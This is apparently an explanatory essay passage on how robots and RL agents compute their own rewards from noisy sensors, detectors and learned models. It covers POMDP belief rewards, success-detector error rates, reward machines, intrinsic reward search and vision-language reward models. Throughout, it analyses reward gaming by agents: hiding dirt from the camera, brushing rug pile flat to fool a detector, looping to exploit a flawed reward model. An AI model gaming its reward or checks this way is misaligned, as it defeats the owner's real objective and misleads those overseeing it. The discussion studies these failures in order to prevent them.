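Dirt in the house is harder to measure than charge in the battery, because a clean kitchen and a kitchen with crumbs behind the refrigerator can produce the same camera image. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model in which the world is in a hidden state s and the agent receives an observation drawn from a distribution ω(s). If two states have the same distribution, no single observation can distinguish them. People who rate AI systems in RLHF have the same difficulty when they see only part of the situation.

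In a minimal example from Li and colleagues, the world is in one of two states, chosen at random, and stays there. Both states always produce the same observation. One action earns 1 in the first state and the other earns 1 in the second, so the agent can only guess, and it is right half the time. If it knew the state, it would be right every time. A correct reward from outside would therefore help a robot in two ways, by scoring its action and by revealing something about the hidden state. An internal reward can't reveal anything new about the hidden state, because the robot computes it from information it already has.

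Some of this ambiguity disappears if the robot combines observations. There are three kinds of internal reward, which differ in their inputs:

- An observation-based reward depends only on the latest observation, oₜ₊₁.
- A history-based reward can depend on the whole record of observations and actions, hₜ₊₁.
- A belief-based reward depends on the belief state bₜ, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world in light of the history.

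The robot can update its belief state at each step with Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ ω(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum predicts where the dirt will be after the action, using the probabilities P of moving from one state to another. The first factor then raises the probability of states in which the new observation was likely. The ∝ means the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. It can then calculate the expected grams of dirt in the house, D̄(b) = Σₛ b(s)D(s), and reward itself with D̄(bₜ) − D̄(bₜ₊₁).

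Suppose the robot sees 20 grams of crumbs on the kitchen floor. It might vacuum them into its bag, sweep them under the refrigerator, or turn to face the wall. The table gives the reward for each of these:

| Reward | Into the bag | Under the refrigerator | Facing the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: grams removed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Observation-based: minus the grams visible in the latest image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
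| History-based: fall in visible grams between two images of the same spot | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Belief-based: fall in expected grams, from images and particle count | About 20 | About 0 | 0 |

The observation-based reward has a maximum of 0, so the robot does as well by turning around as by cleaning. The history-based reward removes this problem because the robot has to look at the same spot twice. The belief-based reward also uses the particle count. If the crumbs have left the image but few particles have passed the dust sensor, most of the crumbs must still be in the house.

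A belief state contains no information beyond the history, so in principle a designer could write a history-based reward that does equally well. The belief state adds a systematic way to combine the evidence, which requires a model of how dirt moves and how the sensors respond. If that model left out the gap under the refrigerator, the belief-based reward would also be 20 in the second column.

A belief-based reward also changes when the robot learns something. If the model's estimates are right on average, good and bad surprises cancel out. But suppose the model estimates 10 grams of dirt in the bedroom, the average is 30, and the robot can collect 15 per visit. The estimate rises by 20 when the robot enters and falls by 15 when it cleans. The robot earns −5 for the visit, so it will learn to stay out of the bedroom, although each visit would remove 15 grams. If the model instead estimated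 30 grams in a room that held 10, the robot would earn 20 just for looking. Researchers have nevertheless proposed belief-based rewards as a remedy for agents that tamper with their own sensors.

The robot can also act to distinguish states that look alike. Floreano and Urzelai describe a small robot that evolved to pick up ping-pong balls, although its infrared sensors were too coarse to distinguish a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backward until they detected something and then turned on the spot. The turn moved the object across several neighboring sensors, and their combined readings were enough to identify it. A cleaning robot could similarly look at a dark patch from two angles to check whether it is dirt or a shadow before computing any reward.

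### The arithmetic of a success detector

Many household tasks either succeed or fail. For these tasks, the robot can use a detector, such as software that judges from the camera image whether a rug is clean, and give itself a reward of 1 whenever the detector reports success. Suppose the detector recognizes 90% of real successes but also reports success after 5% of failures. How much these false positives matter depends on how often the robot succeeds.

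If the robot succeeds on 10% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts include 100 successes, of which the detector recognizes 90. The other 900 attempts produce 45 false positives, so 90 of the robot's 135 rewards, or two thirds, are correct. If it succeeds on only 1% of 1,000 attempts, it receives 9 correct rewards and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% are correct. A robot that has just begun to learn a hard task will often succeed this rarely.

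Better detectors have the same problem with rarer events. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated robot looking for a coffee machine on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain one. Its detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. When it reports a machine, the probability that there is one is only 65%.

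Perhaps surprisingly, a detector whose rewards are mostly undeserved can still rank policies correctly. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected reward per attempt is

0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

This rises with p, so a policy that succeeds more often always earns a higher average reward. The errors still slow learning. The robot would need about 6,500 attempts with each policy to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 2% success rate, if the difference in average reward must be twice its standard error. With a perfect detector, it would need about 1,200.

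The ranking is only reliable, however, if every policy makes the same number of attempts. Suppose the robot can spend an hour on either four careful attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, or 100 hopeless ones. On average, the careful attempts earn 4 × 0.815 = 3.26, while the hopeless ones earn 100 × 0.05 = 5. A designer who knows the error rates can fix this by subtracting 0.05 from the reward for every attempt, so that hopeless attempts earn nothing on average.

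Subtracting a constant doesn't help if the error rate depends on what the robot does. Suppose one policy cleans the rug on 30% of attempts and earns 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.3, or 0.305. Another policy only brushes the pile flat, which hides the dirt from the camera 40% of the time. It never cleans the rug but earns 0.40, more than any policy with the usual error rates that succeeds on fewer than about 41% of attempts. Bayes' rule won't correct this either if the robot keeps assuming a false positive rate of 5%.

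A second detector can correct it if the two detectors fail for different reasons. Suppose the robot also judges success from its dust sensor, with the same 90% and 5% rates, and rewards itself only when both detectors agree that it succeeded. If their errors are independent, 81% of successes and 0.25% of failures earn a reward. At a 1% success rate, about 77% of rewards follow real successes, compared with 15% before. Brushing the pile flat sends no particles past the dust sensor, so that policy now earns 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02, while the policy that cleans the rug 30% of the time earns about 0.245. A second photograph from the same camera would help much less, because flattened pile would probably look clean in both.

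### Keeping track of a task with unreliable detectors

Some tasks have stages, such as when the robot has to empty its bag and then return to its dock. A reward machine represents such a task as a diagram of stages, in which named events (such as "bag empty" or "at the dock") move the agent from one stage to the next and some moves carry a reward. The agent needs to know which stage it is in, but it can lose track if its event detectors make mistakes.

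Li and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to estimate its stage:

- The naive method treats an event as having happened if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each stage, and treats the detector's output at every step as fresh evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the stage from the whole history, using a model that accounts for how repeated detections are related.

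In the first test environment, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. One nearby cell contains pyrite, although the robot's detector gives it a 60% chance of being gold. With the naive method, the robot typically digs there and goes straight to the depot. With independent updating, it digs repeatedly in the same cell. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, the robot's estimate that it has found some rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, although only the first dig can make a difference. With temporal dependency modelling, the robot digs in several different cells, which does improve its chances of finding gold.

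In a second environment, the agent can see a traffic light only when it drives forward. With the naive method, the agent often reverses through the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so when the agent can't see it, it always concludes that it hasn't run a red light. With the other two methods, the agent waits for green.

The third environment resembles the cleaning robot's task. An agent has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house, and each chore has a one-third chance of having been done already. With independent updating, the agent often wanders outside the kitchen and never goes in. It counts the one-third chance again at each step, so after t steps its estimate that a given chore is done has risen to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, this is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three. The true probability that all three are done is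 1 in 27, or about 4%. The naive method works here by luck. Because one third is less than one half, it assumes that no chore is done, so the agent goes into the kitchen to check.

Li and colleagues prove that independent updating has another flaw. Suppose that after an ambiguous observation, the agent assigns a 50% probability to having moved to a later stage, and the diagram has no arrows leading back from that stage. If the next observation shows that the move never happened, the probability should fall to zero. But the update can only move probability along the arrows, so the probability of the later stage stays at 50% or more.

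Temporal dependency modelling did well in all the environments and learned about as fast as an agent with access to the true events. A standard learning algorithm with memory but no knowledge of the stages made little progress in any of them. However, outside the gold-mining example, Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true stages, and a robot's owner would need a source of such labels.

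These agents also received the correct reward during training and used the detectors only to estimate their stage. If the kitchen agent had computed its own reward from its estimate, it could have waited in the foyer, left the house and collected about 95% of the full reward with the kitchen still dirty.

Parac and colleagues' agents do learn from a reward that they compute from unreliable detectors. If bₜ(success) and bₜ(failure) are the probabilities of having completed the task and of having failed beyond recovery, the reward for one step is

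[bₜ₊₁(success) − bₜ(success)] − [bₜ₊₁(failure) − bₜ(failure)]

For example, an observation that raises the probability of success from 10% to 75% earns a reward of 0.65. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. The agents also had to learn the diagram of stages from their own noisy records.

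In the main tests, the detector for the first event in each task was correct with a probability of 100%, 90% or 80%. The agents delivered coffee and mail in a simulated office at all three levels of accuracy. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, they succeeded at 100% and 90% but did worse at 80%. An earlier method that assumes every detection is correct worked in the office with perfect detectors but did worse with noisy ones.

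With detectors at 80%, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because records without a mistake become exponentially rarer as sequences get longer. Small errors also added up within an episode. The agents updated their probabilities as in independent belief updating, so when all the detectors were noisy, each step slightly raised the estimated probability of success. With a diagram that the researchers had written by hand, this could end episodes before the agent had finished. The diagram that the agents learned slowed the build-up and led to better performance.

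All these results depend on one outside signal. At the end of each episode, the agent learns for certain whether it reached the goal, and uses this to correct its diagram. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. The cleaning robot's owner, for example, would inspect the room after each run, at least while the robot is learning.

### Robots that timed themselves

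In some tasks, the designer can arrange the surroundings so that an easy measurement is enough. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) wanted the Sony Aibo, a four-legged robot, to walk faster. A legged robot cannot easily measure its own speed, so they placed pairs of landmarks on a field and had each Aibo time its walk between them. The distance was fixed, so a shorter time always meant a higher speed.

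Twelve numbers, such as the height of each step and the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground, described the gait. In every round, three Aibos tried 15 random variations on the current gait. The timings were noisy, so the robots tested each variation three times, and the program used the average. For each of the twelve numbers, the program then compared the average scores of the variations that raised, lowered or didn't change that number, and adjusted the gait accordingly.

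In *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Kohl and Stone, 2004), Aibo robots learned to walk at 291 millimeters per second after 23 rounds of training, which took about three hours and just over 1,000 walks across the field. The team's best hand-tuned gait had reached 245. The learned gait was among the fastest known for the Aibo, although another group had reached 296. During training, people helped only by changing the batteries.

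The designers had assumed that the best trot would always keep two feet on the ground, but in the learned gait each foot was meant to touch the ground only 43% of the time. A score for how closely the legs followed the expected rhythm would have discouraged this gait.

The Aibo had to travel to earn a good score, which it could easily compute without outside measuring equipment, though it needed landmarks. Without landmarks, a robot would have to use something like Floreano and Urzelai's walking score, which is also easy to compute but is entirely internal and may reward dancing on the spot.

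Measuring more from outside doesn't always help. Floreano and Urzelai's predators caught their prey by ambush but still scored badly on distance from the prey. Floreano and Urzelai add that an outside observer's score may demand behavior too difficult for the robot's sensors or control system. For example, the prey was faster than the predators, so most attempts to stay close to it would have failed.

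The Aibo's timing was a good measure of speed, but its designers also needed the robot to see well, because it played soccer and had to find the ball with a camera mounted on its moving body. Saggar, D'Silva and colleagues (2007) report in *Autonomous Learning of Stable Quadruped Locomotion* that fast gaits often shook the camera and made it harder for the robot to see. They therefore trained a later Aibo model for both speed and stability. The resulting gait was reasonably fast and much steadier, and they found it could significantly improve the robot's object recognition.

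## How the match between reward and objective changes over time

The Aibo's designers fixed its reward before training began, so only the gait changed. Natural selection, by contrast, alters animals' rewards over many generations, and engineers can change a robot's reward between versions. An agent can also learn its reward within its lifetime from outside feedback, such as an owner's ratings. After the feedback stops, the learned reward may match the objective less closely as the agent encounters new situations or its sensors age.

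### Selecting a reward over many lifetimes

One way to compare reward functions is to let an agent live a whole life with each of them and score the results. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward as the one with the highest expected score:

R_I* = arg max E[F(h)]

The search for R_I*, called the optimal reward problem, covers every reward function the agent could compute. F is the fitness function, and h is the record of a life in which the agent learned from R_I. The expectation averages over a range of environments.

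The earlier definition of regret assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. The optimal reward problem instead evaluates a reward by the agent's whole life, including the mistakes it makes while learning. If the search includes a reward that counts fitness, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as that one on average.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from life to life. Each time the animal ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and its fitness rose by one. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

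The animals learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Because the animals are hungry nearly all the time, the first two numbers matter most. The 0.04 gap between them is in effect a penalty for thirst.

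Every reward that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time, but made this so attractive that it ate too rarely.

An animal rewarded only for eating can, in principle, learn to drink first, because Q-learning gradually passes value back from the meal to the drink that made it possible. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately. The small penalty for hunger probably helps by encouraging exploration. The animal's value estimates start near zero, so if every hungry step is penalized, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't. Rewards that gave zero for hunger and a positive number for eating did very poorly, presumably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

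The exhaustive search tried only a fixed set of numbers, so it could have missed better rewards. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that calculated the reward. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had. Adding the animal's position improved the reward slightly more, and adding up to four irrelevant inputs slowed evolution relatively little.

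A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that a good reward can appear unrelated to fitness for the first half of an animal's life. The animal could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behavior could raise fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a smaller penalty for being hungry with a half-open box (−0.01) than for other hungry states (−0.05). The animals therefore practiced opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and were ready to get the food when it appeared. Animals with the best eating-based reward had to learn about boxes after that.

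### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Sorg and colleagues argue that such rewards help because they compensate for an agent's limits. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

The bird's internal reward had two parts. One rewarded eating, and the other rewarded variety, which the designer does not value for its own sake. The variety part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it was 0 for an action the bird had just repeated and 0.98 for one it had last taken there 50 steps earlier.

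In one test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The second part of the reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, because such a bird acts randomly whatever its reward. It also made no difference to a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach any worm. It helped a great deal at planning depths in between. In some cases, a bird with the best internal reward did at least as well as one that was rewarded only for eating and could plan two steps further.

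In another test, planning was practically unlimited, but the bird saw the worm only when it was standing on it and didn't remember which corridors it had checked. Sorg and colleagues measured how much each kind of bird ate:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.009 |
| Acting at random | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

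The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance, averaging fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, probably because after its first meal it kept returning to the only place it had found food, although the next worm was always elsewhere. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.989 to variety and only 0.147 to eating, so the bird patrolled the corridors. Some of the improvement over the first bird came from memory, because the reward function kept track of past actions and the planner did not. A cleaning robot without a map might similarly do better with a bonus for entering rooms it hasn't visited lately, even though its owner only cares whether the rooms are clean.

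Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If they are right, a reward that helps a limited agent can suit it less well once the agent improves. For example, an owner who gave her robot a better planner and a complete dirt map would want to reduce its bonus for variety. Otherwise, the robot would patrol clean rooms when it could drive straight to the dirt.

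### Adjusting the reward during a lifetime

Exhaustive search uses up thousands of lifetimes, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that it does not scale. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to improve the reward within one lifetime. Their method treats the numbers in the reward, θ, as adjustable settings for the agent's behavior. Planning turns the reward into a score for each action, and the agent chooses action a with a probability μ(a) that rises with its score. After each action, the method makes two updates:

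z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(r_E z − λθ)

The gradient ∇μ(a) describes how changes in θ would alter the probability of the action just taken. The first update keeps a fading record, z, of the changes that would have made recent actions more likely. The second moves the reward in that direction whenever the designer's own reward, r_E, is positive. For example, if the bird eats a worm soon after its taste for variety led it into a new corridor, the weight on variety goes up. The constant α sets the speed of learning, β sets the length of the record, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

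Sorg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method settles at a stable reward, which is typically a local optimum. They also prove that a flexible enough reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model of the environment. Such a reward includes corrections for the model's errors, so it could mislead the agent if someone later gave the agent an accurate model.

The method needs r_E at every step, which a simulator can provide but a robot alone in a house doesn't have. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, trained a simulated humanoid robot at two levels. At the lower level, a policy learned to walk from the current reward. At the upper level, the program adjusted the reward to improve the policy's long-term performance. The policy received only partial observations, while the reward could use the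 simulated robot's full state.

On four standard simulated tasks, policies learned faster and scored higher with these rewards than with the original hand-written rewards or with two other methods of learning rewards. Lu and colleagues then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and transferred it to the physical robot, which walked without further tuning. The physical robot used the finished policy and didn't continue to learn, so this success is not evidence that the learned reward could guide learning in the real world.

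*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes RLHF in the same two-level form. The lower level trains a policy on the reward model, and the upper level adjusts the reward model to agree with people's judgments. The outside information here comes from people, who may not always be available.

### A reward learned from a caregiver

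Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied what happens to a learner when its caregivers leave. The learner moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square. Each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carried none.

The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. An ordinary learner then quickly stopped reaching the square. It was learning correctly from the remaining rewards, since moving forward now brought only penalties.

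A second learner used the caregiver's rewards to train a network, the internalized social reward model, to predict the caregiver's reward for a given state and action. Because most steps earned no reward, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced the training examples to include enough of the rare rewards. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the missing rewards, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

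The network also helped the learner in new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners with a caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then tested them without the caregiver on grids with five. Learners that kept learning from the network's rewards did significantly better than learners whose policy was frozen when the caregiver left. They did not do significantly better or worse than learners that received the caregiver's true rewards on the new grids, although with ten runs per condition the test could have missed a small difference.

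A reward can carry over to new situations better than a policy because its task is simpler. The reward network only has to recognize when the learner reaches the green square, while the policy has to choose a whole route around unfamiliar obstacles. If a cleaning robot learned from its owner what a clean rug looks like, it could use that knowledge to learn a new route after she rearranged the furniture.

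The network needs enough data, however. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the square less often. It had found inconsistencies in the network's rewards and moved in loops to collect reward from them. Each doubling of the data cut the network's mean squared error about tenfold. If this trend held over the whole range, the error with a twelfth of the data would be almost 4,000 times as large.

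Even small errors can cause looping because the learner can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. If the network gave a reward of 0.1 for every step of a loop, the learner would collect 2 over 20 steps, minus the penalty for moving, compared with 0.4 for reaching the square once.

The internal reward also depends on what the caregiver chooses to reward. In another version, the learner had to move a boulder so that a second agent could reach its goal. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the second agent arrived, and the learner kept helping on new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a caregiver might more naturally reward the learner as soon as the boulder is out of the way. The learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, whether or not it helped anyone.

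### When the reward model and the policy learn together

While the caregiver was present, the policy learned from her actual rewards, so early mistakes in the network did no harm. Many agents lack this protection because their policy depends on the reward model from the start. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can slow learning in both the policy and the reward model. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated humanoid robot walks around a table to count objects, some hidden behind others. A network estimates the count from the robot's camera images, and the robot earns a reward when the network assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

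At first the network counts badly, so the rewards are noisy and the robot doesn't learn where to look. As a result, the network gets uninformative images and doesn't learn to count. Li and colleagues measured the effect on a similar task, in which a policy moves a small window over a cluttered image to identify a digit. They replaced the network that was still learning with a fixed copy from a finished training run. The policy then learned faster and reached a higher accuracy. (They call this swap "reward hacking", but it has nothing to do with the failure described earlier.)

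Their remedy is to change how the network's output becomes a reward. Let y be the correct answer, p(y) its probability before the agent has seen anything, and q(y|τ) the probability the network gives it after the agent's observations and actions τ. A common reward is log q(y|τ) − log p(y). The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the network's estimate is too low by 0.015, the reward falls by 1.39 when the probability should be 0.02, but only by about 0.02 when it should be 0.8. Li and colleagues use this reward instead:

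r = max(q(y|τ) − p(y), 0)

Without the logarithm, an error of 0.015 changes the difference by 0.015 in both cases. The maximum removes negative values, which are probably due to network errors, since looking at the objects should rarely make the correct count seem less likely.

Agents trained faster and reached higher final accuracy on both the digit and the counting tasks with this reward than with a logarithmic reward or one given only for correct answers. On a third task, in which an agent learns up to 128 distinguishable skills, the new reward matched a more complex method that uses several networks. All three rewards worked about equally well on the digit task with the fixed network, which suggests that the new reward's advantage comes from reducing the effect of noise.

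The analysis assumes that the network's errors average to zero, which Li and colleagues checked only on the digit task. Clipping would not help the cleaning robot with the flattened rug from the previous section, because its detector's errors consistently favor one behavior. Li and colleagues list RLHF as another case in which policy and reward model depend on each other, but did not test their remedy on it.

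### How digestion corrects taste

Animals also learn part of their reward from a slower, more reliable signal. They judge a food by its taste at first, and digestion later corrects that estimate. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward for a mouthful is

r = drive(H) − drive(H + K̂)

where H is the state of the body and K̂ is the effect that the animal expects from the taste. The body itself changes by the true effect, K.

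*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes how animals correct the value of a food after eating it. They learn to avoid its taste if it made them ill and to prefer its flavor if it provided nutrients and energy. In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025), Weber, Yee and colleagues argue that the reward of food is sustained by signals that arise during digestion, without the eater's awareness. They therefore propose treating primary reward as an evaluation of what an action does for the body, given its current state, rather than as immediate pleasure.

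Several kinds of signal could provide this correction. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* describes nerves that sense how full the gut is, which provides an estimate of the energy that will soon be available. The hormone leptin signals the body's energy state over a longer period.

In a simple model of the correction, K̂ moves part of the way toward K after each meal. Suppose a sweet drink at first tastes as if it contained 100 kilocalories but contains none, and each drink corrects a fifth of the remaining error. After ten drinks, the estimate based on taste falls from 100 to about 11 kilocalories.

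Nutrition delivered without taste has little immediate effect as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the drive as much as food the animal eats. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, food delivered straight to the stomach doesn't reinforce actions unless the volume is large, partly because its effect comes too slowly to reward any particular action. The article concludes that gut signals change the reward value of flavors through learning but are not themselves the main reward. Weber and colleagues disagree with the article about which signal to call the "primary reward", but on both accounts digestion keeps the value of a taste in line with its benefit.

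The same article reports that, over a few meals, people learn to eat more of a low-energy food and less of a high-energy one, although hungry animals learn to choose the high-energy food. The formula above can account for both. When K̂ is small, each mouthful earns less reward, so the animal prefers other food. But if nothing else is available, it eats more, because the expected drive takes more mouthfuls to reach its minimum.

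The correcting signal can also fail. Sung and Small argue that regularly eating an unhealthy diet makes people less sensitive to the internal signals that drive food reward. On this view, people overeat because these signals no longer accurately correct the values they assign to foods, not because of pleasure.

A cleaning robot could have something like digestion if its designer put a scale under the dust bag. The robot would get an immediate reward for each pass based on its camera images. At the end of the day, it would compare the total reward with the weight added to the bag and correct its camera-based estimates. Sweeping crumbs under the refrigerator would gradually lose its reward, without any help from the owner. However, carpet fluff would still count as dirt because it also adds weight to the bag.

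### Frozen and refreshed reward models

If the owner stops marking the robot's runs, the robot can keep its learned reward model unchanged, as robots that score themselves with a frozen copy of their own model do. If she keeps marking some of them, the robot can retrain the reward model on the new marks, much as developers do in repeated rounds of RLHF. Retraining on the model's own scores would add no outside information about the objective.

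A frozen reward model can be good enough when new situations resemble the old ones. This was the case on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grids with five obstacles, where the green square looked the same as before.

New marks matter more when the policy seeks out the model's mistakes, because they catch the errors it exploits, though only after it has begun to exploit them. In the earlier example, the robot's reward was too high for facing the wall, which the robot had done on only 0.1% of evenings. If the owner inspected one random evening a week, she would expect to catch this mistake about once in 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. But once the robot had learned to face the wall every evening, she would catch it at her next inspection. If one mark were enough to correct the model, the robot would face the wall for at most a week, while a robot with a frozen model would do so indefinitely.

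Aging sensors cause errors even if the robot's behavior stays the same. The success detector in the previous section recognized 90% of successes and reported success after 5% of failures, and the designer subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each attempt. Suppose the lens slowly becomes cloudy and hides some of the dirt, so the detector now reports success after 95% of successes and 25% of failures. A hopeless attempt now earns 0.20 on average instead of nothing. In an hour, 100 hopeless attempts earn 20, while four careful attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, earn about 3.3, so the reward now favors hopeless attempts over the careful cleaning it used to favor.

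To fix this, the owner has to measure the new error rate precisely. If she inspects 200 failed attempts, her estimate of the 25% rate will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An estimate 3 points too low would leave a reward of 0.03 for each hopeless attempt, or 3 per hour, which is still more than the 2.6 from careful cleaning. She would need to inspect about 1,100 failures before an error of two standard errors became harmless. It would be easier to clean the lens or limit the number of attempts.

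Old data can also make a refresh less effective. Luo, Lv and colleagues point out in *Embodied Learning under Policy and Dynamics Shifts* that robots often learn from stored experience that no longer matches their current physical condition, which biases their value estimates and can make learning collapse. Their work concerns values, and measurements of how reward models drift on aging robots are hard to find. But a reward model has a similar problem if most of its marked images date from before the lens became cloudy, so the robot should give recent marks more weight. The robot's value estimates also need time to adjust to the new reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Q-learner needs 22 updates to remove 90% of the old reward's influence on its estimate for a one-step decision.

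Inspections take the owner's time, so she has to decide when to stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more reward from the caregiver would improve its internal model too little to justify providing it. In their grids, the caregiver could leave for good because the meaning of the green square never changed. In a real house, the benefit of another inspection rises again whenever the lens clouds over or the owner buys a new carpet.

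## How robots score themselves with learned vision models

A detector for clean rugs can't measure whether a robot has opened a drawer. To avoid building a new detector for every task, many engineers now start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web that can already recognize drawers, towels and bananas. After further training on recordings of robots, the model can use camera images to estimate how well a robot is carrying out a written instruction.

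### Counting the steps that remain

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, for both the policy and the reward. They first trained it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or an existing policy doing the task. Given an image and a goal, the model learned to predict the demonstrator's next action and the steps-to-go, which is the number of time steps left before the demonstrator reached the goal. Nobody has to label the steps-to-go, because the recording shows how long the demonstrator took.

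The robot then practices with two copies of the trained model. One copy chooses the actions and changes with practice. The other stays frozen and computes the reward. It gives a probability for each possible number of remaining steps, and the average of these numbers is d(o,g), the expected steps-to-go from observation o to goal g. When an action takes the robot from observation o to observation o′, the reward is

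r = d(o,g) − d(o′,g)

The robot therefore earns 3 for an action that brings it three steps closer to the goal. The frozen copy also serves as the success detector, ending the episode when d(o,g) falls to a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this threshold significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. However, the reward and the success detector both depend on d, so they share its errors. If d wrongly drops to zero, the robot receives the full reward for finishing and the episode ends as a success.

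After each episode, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, using a discount factor γ of 0.9. It makes the action more likely if this return is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the return's size.

One of the test tasks uses Aloha, a robot with two arms. The left gripper holds a socket and the right gripper has to push a peg into it. Here is an invented run in which the robot drops the peg:

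| Step | Event | d before | d after | Reward | Return from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the peg | 30 | 18 | 12 | 24.6 |
| 2 | Carries it to the socket | 18 | 5 | 13 | 14.0 |
| 3 | Drops it | 5 | 25 | −20 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Picks it up again | 25 | 15 | 10 | 23.5 |
| 5 | Pushes it in | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15.0 |

The rewards add up to 30 whether or not the robot drops the peg, so the drop lowers the return only because later rewards are discounted. The drop at step 3 had a return of 1.2, but pushing the peg in at that step would have had a return of 5, so over many episodes the robot learns to hold on to the peg. If it had held on, the return from the first step would have been 27.8. If the episode had ended with the peg on the table, the drop would have had a return of −20.

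The real model's estimates sometimes reflected subtle events. In one run, its estimate of the remaining time rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high when the robot picked it up at an angle that wouldn't fit. The estimate fell when the robot dropped the peg again, since the robot could now grasp it properly. In another run, the socket began to slip from the left gripper. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views and invisible in the others, but the model's predictions immediately spread over a wide range of remaining times. Ghasemipour and colleagues picked out these examples, so we can't tell from them how often the model detects such events.

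### Why the reward depends on the demonstrators' skill

Suppose the objective is to reach the goal quickly, so that every step before the goal costs 1. An agent that behaved like the demonstrators would then collect −d(o,g) in total, starting from observation o. If we write μ for the demonstrators' policy, its value is V(o) = −d(o,g), and the reward is V(o′) − V(o). Adding and subtracting γV(o′) gives

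r = (1 − γ)V(o′) + [γV(o′) − V(o)]

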